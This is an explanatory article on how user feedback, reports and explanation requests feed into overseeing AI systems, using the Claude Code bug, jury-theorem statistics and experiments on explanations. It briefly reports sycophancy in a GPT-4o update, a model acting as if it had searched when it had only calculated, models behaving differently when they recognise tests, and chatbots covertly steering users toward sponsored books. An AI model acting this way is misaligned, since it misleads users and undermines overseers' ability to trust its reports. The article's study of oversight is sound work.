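# User Feedback, Explanation Requests and Crowdsourced Oversight of AI Systems

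## How users take part in overseeing AI systems

In crowdsourced oversight of an AI system, many people who don't work for its developer find, judge or correct its failures. Most are ordinary users who press a thumbs-down button under a bad answer, write to the company, ask a chatbot where it got a figure, or check a claim that someone else has posted. Developers want these contributions because people use AI systems in far more ways than any test team can try. The EU's AI Act and a UN General Assembly resolution also call for public feedback once a system is in use, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). However, participation does not reliably improve a system, because many complaints lead to no change and some uses of feedback have made systems worse.

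### From a complaint to a checked fix

On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed how its coding assistant, Claude Code, handles idle sessions. The software normally keeps the Claude model's written reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. Engineers wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's pause by clearing the old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic shipped a fix on April 10. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* credits the fix to users who filed reports or posted reproducible examples.

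That repair came at the end of eight steps. First a user has to notice the failure, and then understand it well enough to describe it. Programmers notice failures more easily because bad code tends to break in front of them, while a fluent wrong answer about tax law may go unnoticed. Describing a failure is harder. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contain any feedback, much of it as bare as "wrong". The user then needs a reporting channel and has to take the trouble to use it. Claude Code has a feedback command, but plenty of people complained on social media instead, and even researchers who hunt for AI flaws often do not know which channels exist.

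The fifth step is the filter, any rule or model that decides which feedback to keep, give less weight, send to a person or discard. Triage is the related job of sorting reports by credibility and severity to decide what comes first and who handles it. Two measures of how well a channel works are precision, the share of reports that turn out to be right, and recall, the share of real failures that somebody reports. For a filter, recall is the share of bad feedback that it catches. Anthropic had trouble at this step when it began looking into user reports in early March, before the idle-session bug existed, and at first could not tell them from ordinary complaints.

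Someone then has to group similar reports. Dai and colleagues observe that one bad experience doesn't necessarily mean the system has a fault, but that many similar ones may indicate one. In this case grouping understandably went badly, because on March 4 Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers. Both changes led users to complain that Claude had got worse, but they affected different users on different dates, so the reports together looked like a vague general decline.

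In the last two steps, someone with authority changes the system and someone checks the change. An earlier Anthropic case shows why the check matters. In August 2025, faulty software for choosing the next word began to degrade some Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), engineers withdrew it from Haiku 3.5 on September 4, then noticed user complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and withdrew it there on September 12. Anthropic kept the incident's public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), open for five more days of monitoring. If the company had stopped paying attention to complaints after the first fix, Opus 3 would presumably have stayed degraded for longer.

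If each of the eight steps from a failure to a checked fix succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of failures would reach a checked fix. Having many affected users helps with the first four steps, because each user gets a separate try. If each has a 0.2% chance of noticing, describing and reporting a fault, a thousand affected users will produce at least one report about 86% of the time. Having many users helps much less once the reports have arrived, because the remaining steps depend on a few people inside one organisation.

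This account of the Claude Code faults comes mostly from Anthropic, and users were more critical. Fortune (2026) reported that users cancelled subscriptions and complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses in the weeks before it acknowledged the faults. Still, the company's admissions are easier to believe because they go against its own interest.

### Why developers' own tests miss failures

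The idle-session bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid it in most of the sessions engineers checked. In the 2025 case, the company's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could open, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A user's report can therefore let engineers examine a failure as well as alert them to it.

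Scale is a more general reason to involve users in oversight. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a model in use often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its developer tested. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of containing a case, while 100 million real conversations will contain about ten.

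Tests also differ in kind from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers, 2026) lists three weaknesses in the usual pre-release evaluations. They cover too few uses, they draw on deliberately difficult or artificial prompts, and models can often tell they are being tested and may behave differently. When the researchers asked a GPT-5.2 model to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations.

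One way to predict how often a new model will misbehave is to take real conversations from an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by half or more, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But it underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, predicting about a twentieth of the eventual rate. And because the replayed conversations come from past users, they cannot contain uses that nobody has yet thought of.

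### Four kinds of participation

A rating is a quick reaction to one output, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. It shows a developer that someone liked or disliked something about the output, but seldom what. Ratings are also rare. Over nine weeks, 372 users of the coding assistant in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of Claude conversations, warns that people who press the thumbs buttons are a self-selected group, so frequencies measured among them should not be used as estimates for general use.

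Developers also look for implicit feedback, which they infer from what users write next, such as a correction or a rephrased question. In the 40,000 sessions that *UXBench* (2026) covers, users pressed "dislike" 65 times but repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely, largely because researchers count it differently. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. A language model given the same task found only about 36% of the messages they had marked.

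A report is a user's statement, sent to someone who could act on it, that a particular output or behaviour was wrong or harmful. It may concern a flaw or an incident, and the difference matters for triage. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not anyone has come to harm. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a violation. A good report helps a developer find the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it. The last detail was relevant to the Claude Code bug, which did not affect customers who reached Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

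An explanation request is a user's question about why a system produced an output or decision, or what it was based on. People tend to ask when something surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found this among prospective users of a kitchen-cleaning robot, and *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues the same about non-expert users of AI generally. A request is therefore a sign that the system did not behave as the user expected, though either the system or the expectation may be wrong.

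Asking for an explanation can give a user grounds for a good report. American law requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who learns that the reason was a missed payment can check the bank statement and, if the payment was made, report that specific error. But even an accurate account of what drove a decision fails if nobody can use it to contest or correct the decision, a point that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) goes further and argues that explanations alone cannot satisfy the right to contest automated decisions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

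Explanation requests can also help with oversight when nobody answers them, because many requests about one kind of output are a warning. Obaidi, Deters and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews*, went through 2,366 reviews of navigation apps from the German company Graphmasters and found 158 places where a user wanted something explained, such as why the app sometimes vibrated. They sorted these by type and matched each type to a team in the company, and the match was right 79.2% of the time. Finding the requests took human effort, because a filter that searched for telltale words flagged 540 reviews as definite or possible cases, but only 148 reviews in the whole set contained a request.

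Counting the requests people actually make also works better than asking them what they would like explained. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) describe a "why-not mentality", in which people accept an explanation when offered one because there seems to be no downside. They propose watching behaviour instead, such as repeated errors or going back and forth between screens.

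The fourth kind of participation is checking other people's claims. Users confirm or dispute what someone else has reported, or attach a correction to a misleading post. Developers can then see whether a claim holds up when others check it, and who checked it. One method, bridging, uses these judgements to rank contributions by whether people who usually disagree both find them helpful. Checking also helps the person who made the original report. In a user audit, ordinary users search a system for harmful behaviour, either spontaneously or in an organised effort. Dai and colleagues note that participants in such an audit were unsure whether what they had found counted as harm when they did not know what others had seen.

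### Feedback as information and as training

Feedback from any of these sources can serve two purposes that people often confuse. People can read and weigh it before deciding whether to change anything, or it can become a reward signal, a score used in training to make a model more likely to give higher-scored answers. A single thumbs button may serve both purposes. A mistaken complaint wastes some of an engineer's time if it reaches one, but in a training set it slightly changes the model for everyone, perhaps without anybody ever reading it.

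Users sometimes reward answers that are not good for them or for others. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests, and that training a model to give praised answers and avoid criticised ones can make it worse. A related danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy.

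User feedback can help models correct faulty answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers and had two models revise all 2,000. The stronger model repaired 86.3% without help and 95.6% with simulated user feedback about the error, while the weaker model improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. On 1,000 answers from real conversations, feedback raised the stronger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the weaker model's from 26% to 53%. These results are less conclusive because revisions were judged by whether they addressed the user's complaint, which favours a model that has seen it.

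Real user feedback also needs sorting before developers train models on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only 47.9% of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, gives useful information about that user but not about everyone who wants the recipe. Using another model to do the sorting is also risky. In real conversations where only the feedback-informed revision fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time when the stronger model wrote it and 54% when the weaker model did.

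Human judgement does not guarantee a good response to user feedback either. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning because users had complained that the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to freeze. People made this decision after reading the complaints and running tests, with no reward signal involved. The change applied to everyone by default, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7 after a second wave of complaints. The users who had complained about the delay evidently did not represent what other users would accept.

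### Oregon's rule for state agencies

The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) requires that users have an opportunity to give feedback on AI-generated results. The policy took effect on June 16, 2026, and applies to executive branch agencies except the Secretary of State and the State Treasurer. Before an agency submits a proposed new use of AI for review, the state's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) requires it to decide how it will collect feedback.

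*User Feedback* (2026), a short State of Oregon standard, calls for custom-built or configured systems to measure satisfaction on each use and for a human to review feedback from employees and members of the public. At minimum, users can give a thumbs up or down. Those who give a thumbs down choose a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other) and can add a description, a screenshot and an email address. The person responsible for the system, or a delegate, rates problems by severity and uses them to guide regular improvements. Before an agency continues using a system, the responsible person should be able to say of any flagged error that "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system".

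Of the eight steps, the standard covers the middle ones best. It provides a reporting channel that takes little effort to use, and it names who must read and sort the reports. It does not address explanation requests or require anyone to confirm that a change worked. Only users of higher-risk systems must be able to take a problem to a human for a response, and the state is still drafting further requirements for those systems. The policy also covers only generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or act with little supervision, so an agency that scores applications with a conventional statistical model need not offer a feedback button to the people it turns down.

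## When many unreliable reports add up to a reliable signal

A developer can learn very little from a single thumbs down, because the person who pressed the button may have been wrong. The developer can learn a great deal from many such reactions, but only if people's mistakes are not all in the same direction. The mathematics goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, studied how likely a majority is to reach the right decision.

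### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose several judges each choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. With three judges, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With eleven judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as the panel grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), provided that the judges are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If that chance is below even, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. For example, if each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

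Unequal skill also weakens the result. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority of the three is right about 79% of the time, so asking the first judge alone would be better. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, as it does when the question is whether a chatbot gave the wrong dose. People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, and for disputes of that kind bridging relies on agreement between opposing camps instead of a bare majority.

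### Shared mistakes

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. For example, they may have read the same inaccurate news story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes have common causes, such as shared evidence or shared habits of thought, so one person's error is usually a sign that others have erred too.

Suppose one question in five fools every judge, and each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, or 70% of the time overall. A majority of three judges is then right 77% of the time, compared with 78% if their errors were independent. For eleven judges, the figures are 79.9% and 92%. However many judges are added, the questions that fool everyone keep the majority's accuracy below 80%. The evidence that members share limits the accuracy of even a very large group. If most users hold the same false belief about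 a medicine, a chatbot's correct answer will attract complaints, and a million more users will only add more complaints.

Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when advisers' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about five times in 100 million. A modest correlation of 0.2 raises this to about five times in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 150 in 10,000.

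Real AI models show the same pattern, which matters to developers who use several of them to sort user feedback. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of effectively independent votes by dividing the number of judges by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges. Here the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise it above about 2.6.

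The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these pairs had also divided the human annotators, so "wrong" here sometimes means disagreeing with most people. Still, unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, so a developer who treated them as near-certain would be mistaken about one time in eleven on similar material.

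### Rare failures among mistaken reports

Even when users are much better than chance at spotting failures, almost all of their reports can be wrong. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations and 1 in 10,000 contains a serious failure, there are 1,000 failures. If users report 1 in 100 of these, the developer receives 10 true reports. If users also mistakenly report 1 in 1,000 of the other conversations, the developer receives about 10,000 false reports. Users are ten times as likely to report a conversation with a failure as one without, but only about 1 in 1,000 reports is true because failures are so rare.

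Grouping reports by topic helps. Suppose the ten true reports all concern one topic, such as the dose of a particular drug, and the mistaken ones are equally likely to fall under any of 2,000 topics. Each topic then gets about five mistaken reports on average, but about 64 topics get ten or more by chance. The faulty topic gets about 15 on average, ten true and five mistaken. Setting the alarm at 15 reports would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would also miss the faulty topic almost half the time.

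If the developer adds a filter that removes nine in ten mistaken reports, an average of 0.5 remain per topic, and practically no topic reaches ten by chance. The developer can then safely lower the alarm threshold to five, as the table shows.

| Filter | Alarm set at | Sound topics that reach it by chance | Chance that the faulty topic reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 reports | about 64 | 93% |
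| None | 15 reports | about 0.5 | 53% |
| Removes 90% of mistaken reports | 5 reports | about 0.3 | 98% |
| Removes 90% of mistaken reports and 50% of true ones | 5 reports | about 0.3 | 64% |

A filter that discards half the true reports loses most of its advantage, because true reports are so scarce in this example that discarding one does far more harm than keeping a false one.

The most generous assumption here is that mistaken reports are spread evenly. In practice they would probably cluster around popular or controversial topics, and an organised campaign could create a cluster on purpose. A topic with ten times the usual traffic would draw about 50 mistaken reports even with no fault. A developer therefore has to compare each topic's reports with that topic's normal rate. Comparisons between products have the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*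 (2026) points out that raw counts do not distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one.

### Estimating reliability when nobody knows the truth

A developer could give more weight to reliable contributors' judgements if it knew who those contributors were. Normally it would check their past answers, but often nobody knows the correct ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied a medical version of this problem, where observers make errors in recording facts about patients and the true facts are unavailable. Their method estimates the true facts and each observer's error rates together, by guessing one, using it to estimate the other, and repeating.

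Suppose five users, A to E, each judge the same ten chatbot answers as faulty or fine. C alone disagrees with the others on answers 1 to 3, D alone on answers 4 to 6, and E alone on answers 7 to 9. On answer 10, A and B say "faulty" while C, D and E say "fine". A simplified version of the method, which gives each user a single accuracy figure and assumes that faulty and fine answers are equally common, goes like this:

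1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth. Answer 10 counts as fine.
2. Score each user against that guess. A and B match it on nine answers out of ten, and C, D and E on seven.
3. Use the scores to weigh the votes. A user who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and one who is right 70% of the time multiplies them by about 2.3. On answer 10, A and B together give odds of 81 to 1 for "faulty", while C, D and E give about 12.7 to 1 for "fine". The balance is about 6.4 to 1 for "faulty", a probability of 86%.
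4. Score the users again, this time against these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

| | First scores | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A and B | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy of C, D and E | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Probability that answer 10 is faulty | 86% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

The method has overturned a three-to-two majority without anybody checking answer 10. The full version also estimates how common each kind of answer is and gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer. This lets it detect a user who calls almost everything faulty. A trust score for each user's account uses a similar idea.

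Dawid and Skene's procedure finds the best fit to the votes, which may not be the truth. Ten answers are too few to show that A and B are infallible. The votes would fit equally well if A and B were always wrong and the others were right 40% of the time. Starting from the majority verdict leads to the right explanation only if users are better than chance on the whole. A and B might also be one person with two accounts, or two people with the same misconception, and the method would still rate them as the most accurate because it relies only on agreement. In Kohli's experiments, this method and a simpler accuracy weighting, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the models' actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

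The method is also hard to apply to ordinary chatbot ratings, because it needs several people to judge the same items and each person to judge several. Most chatbot conversations have one user, so a developer would first have to show the same answer to many people or group very similar answers.

### Harms that users do not see

Users' reports add up to a reliable signal only if users are more likely to report a faulty answer than a sound one, their errors are largely independent, and each problem attracts enough reports to stand out from chance. Users must also be able to see the failure, and some kinds of harm are not visible to them however many people take part.

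Dai and colleagues note that absurd answers from the sycophantic ChatGPT update were easy to post and laugh at, so complaints spread quickly and reached OpenAI. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe delusions that had built up over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. When harm develops this slowly, there may be no single answer that looks bad enough to report.

Other harm is hard for users to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot told to push them. Only 22.3% of these chatbot users noticed any bias, and only 14.6%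 did when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. Those who noticed were usually right, since about 80% of the books they named in the openly persuasive version were sponsored. A report button would therefore have collected mostly accurate reports but missed most of the people who were steered.

Satisfaction ratings would have been misleading here, because people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search engine. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with opinionated AI models, similarly warns that users' satisfaction may mask a model's influence on them. But the harm in the book experiment was mild, since most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still did after learning about the sponsorship.

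Users can also give high ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, and used a classifier to flag those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. Users evidently do give lower ratings when they recognise a harm. However, these ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

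Finally, some harms can be detected only across many cases. A refused mortgage applicant cannot tell from one refusal whether the lender treats people of the same age, sex and race worse than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that uses reports to find out. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system, and raises an alarm when the first exceeds the second by a chosen factor. It updates with each new report and adjusts for the number of groups being checked.

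They tried it on 2019 records from three large American mortgage lenders, in which journalists had already found racial disparities, but they had to simulate who would complain. With the factor set at 1.2 and financially healthy applicants the most likely to report, one version of the test flagged a group after about 640 reports on average. Members of the flagged groups were about 1.7 times as likely as the average applicant to be financially healthy and refused a loan. With the factor at 1.8, the same version needed about 16,400 reports. The test can therefore detect modest disparities, but only if many people use the reporting channel.

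### Who reports

Reports do not come from a fair sample of the people affected, though all these calculations treat them as if they did. A group may file more than its share of reports because the system treats it worse, or because its members complain more readily. The mortgage test handles this by assuming a limit on how much readiness to report varies. If no group reports its harms more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, then a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must suffer harm at 1.4 times the average rate or more, since 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. This conclusion depends on the figure of 1.25, which cannot be worked out from the reports themselves.

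Duplicate reports can sometimes help show whether a neighbourhood with few reports has few problems or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied how quickly residents of New York and Chicago report problems such as fallen trees. They used the first report only to establish that a problem existed, then counted how many more arrived before the city inspected it. If three fallen trees each wait ten days for inspection after the first report and draw six more reports in total, the rate is six in 30 days, or one every five days. Such a tree should therefore also wait an average of five days for its first report.

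On this measure, people in some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as people in others, even after the researchers accounted for the type of problem. In New York, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population reported faster. A city that responds to problems in the order it hears of them will therefore reach those neighbourhoods sooner.

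The technique does not work for a bad answer in a private conversation, because only one person sees it. It might work for a fault that affects many people at once, such as the Claude Code bug. A developer that knows which accounts were affected could check which of them complained between the first report and the fix, and so learn how likely different kinds of users are to report a problem.

The mix of people who give feedback also changes over time. In the Google data behind *Reading Between the Lines*, developers whose messages to the coding assistant were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use it in the next (a correlation of 0.15), so some of the unhappiest users may drop out of the feedback altogether. *Who's in Charge?* found that flagged conversations made up a growing share of Claude's rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be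 a real increase, but the study could not rule out other causes. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may give less feedback about those, and other kinds of conversation would then make up more of the sample even if they were no more common than before.

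## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

In controlled experiments, AI systems' explanations have usually done more to make wrong answers convincing, by sounding plausible, than to help people see where the system went wrong. They have helped mainly when they gave people something they could easily check for themselves. These results matter for user feedback because users can report only the failures they notice, and they miss many. Having systems explain their answers, either automatically or on request, is a common suggestion for helping users notice more.

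### What each kind of explanation lets a user check

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of research on correcting models through their explanations, distinguishes four kinds of explanation: highlighted inputs, influential examples, rules and general concepts. Chatbots mostly offer two others, links to sources and a written account of the model's reasons. The table covers the four kinds that ordinary users are most likely to see.

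| Explanation | Example | What the user can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The words that led an email program to file a message under "travel" | Whether the system relied on something relevant | Whether the answer is right |
| Similar examples | Past loan applications that most influenced a refusal | Whether those cases really resemble this one | Which resemblance mattered to the system |
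| Cited sources | A link to a government page, or a passage from it | Whether the source exists and supports the answer | Whether the system used it to produce the answer |
| The model's own account | A paragraph of reasons or a step-by-step solution | Whether the steps follow and the stated facts are true | Whether these reasons produced the answer |

Some explanations also let the user correct the system. In 2015 Todd Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, a program that tries to sort messages by topic and shows the user every word it uses to do so. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), they wanted its explanations to be complete and no simpler than the system, but not overwhelming. They also wanted users to be able to correct the faults the explanations revealed. This works for a program that relies on a list of words, but nobody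 can give a user a complete list of what a large language model takes into account, because its answers depend on billions of numerical settings.

Highlighting is less reliable when nobody knows which fault to look for, as is usually the case for someone using a finished product. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately trained models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a blurred background. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the fault to someone who didn't know about it. None did so reliably, especially when the signal was hard to see. Highlighting also sometimes pointed to an irrelevant signal that the model was not using, which could lead a user to report a fault that does not exist. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some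 methods may detect unknown faults.

### The cost of checking

Researchers had doubts about explanations before chatbots were common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people do three sets of tasks with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's recommendations, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made them more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

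Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that such results occur because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A reader can check a worked sum by redoing each line, but no explanation lets a reader verify a forecast that a borrower will default, because the outcome is still in the future. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks are more like the forecast.

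People also have to find checking worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance, or accepting an AI's wrong answers, as partly a choice about how much effort to spend. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the researchers made the task harder to do without them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing the task well.

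An explanation can help or hinder people in catching AI errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a wrong answer would waste ten minutes of a user's time, and the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer is wrong. It is then worth spending up to two minutes to check, so the user should check if it takes one minute. If a fluent explanation lowers the perceived chance of error to 5%, it is worth spending only 30 seconds, and the user will skip the check even though the answer is no more likely to be right. But if the explanation includes a passage that lets the user verify the answer in ten seconds, checking is still worthwhile.

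### Chatbot answers with reasons and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on chatbots. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

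| What came with Theta's answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 25.6% |

The results agreed with the finding of Bansal and colleagues. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, which helped when Theta was right and hurt when it was wrong. Sources helped in both cases. When Theta was wrong, people did about as well with both an explanation and sources as they did with neither.

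The last column also matters for oversight. Giving an explanation by default cut people's wish to ask more about a wrong answer by more than half, so a chatbot that always gives reasons may receive fewer of the requests that can help a developer notice a problem.

Even with links to sources, participants missed most errors, partly because 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. People who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still answered incorrectly, even though the linked pages were generally accurate. People who clicked also spent about a minute longer on the question.

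Participants sometimes noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and people who saw one of them answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for people who saw a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

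Evidence helps users more when they don't have to search for it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the fact was correct.

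| Support | Time per correct judgement | Facts accepted | Judgements that were correct | Wrong facts caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but there was a large difference in the errors they caught. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because accepting a wrong fact raises the acceptance rate and lowers accuracy. With 30% of facts wrong, acceptance minus accuracy equals 0.6 times the share of wrong facts accepted, minus 0.3. For the AI explanation, 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so people accepted about 60% of the wrong facts and caught about 40%. They made up for this in overall accuracy by accepting nearly every correct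 fact.

This was a severe test, because the researchers instructed the model to justify each fact, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a second AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong fact anyway, and people would probably have caught even fewer wrong facts without those objections. On facts that summarised several parts of an article, people did somewhat better with the full text than with the paragraphs, though the difference was not significant.

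Commercial chatbots mostly show links, and people seldom use them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users were the most active, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots sometimes misrepresent a source or invent one, so links offer little protection to users who don't open them.

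Showing people the evidence next to an AI's answer should help them catch errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026) varied whether 208 crowdworkers using an AI fact-checking system saw the underlying evidence, an explanation or both. Participants treated the evidence as the most important consideration whether or not they also had an explanation, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study. They also engaged with the sources much more than people usually engage with links.

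### Cases where written explanations helped

Written explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, 27 people chose the missing panel in a visual pattern, saw the AI's choice, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's choice and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

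The results were very different for the LSAT questions, where 80 people worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its written explanation were right 72.5% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the explanation raised the share of people who found the right answer from 27.5% to 47.5%. The tasks may differ because of how hard the explanations are to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, whereas comparing a written description with a complicated picture takes more work.

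The LSAT result warrants caution. Each version had only 20 participants, and even with the best support, people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, probably by mistake, so it is unclear whether the improvement in catching errors is statistically significant.

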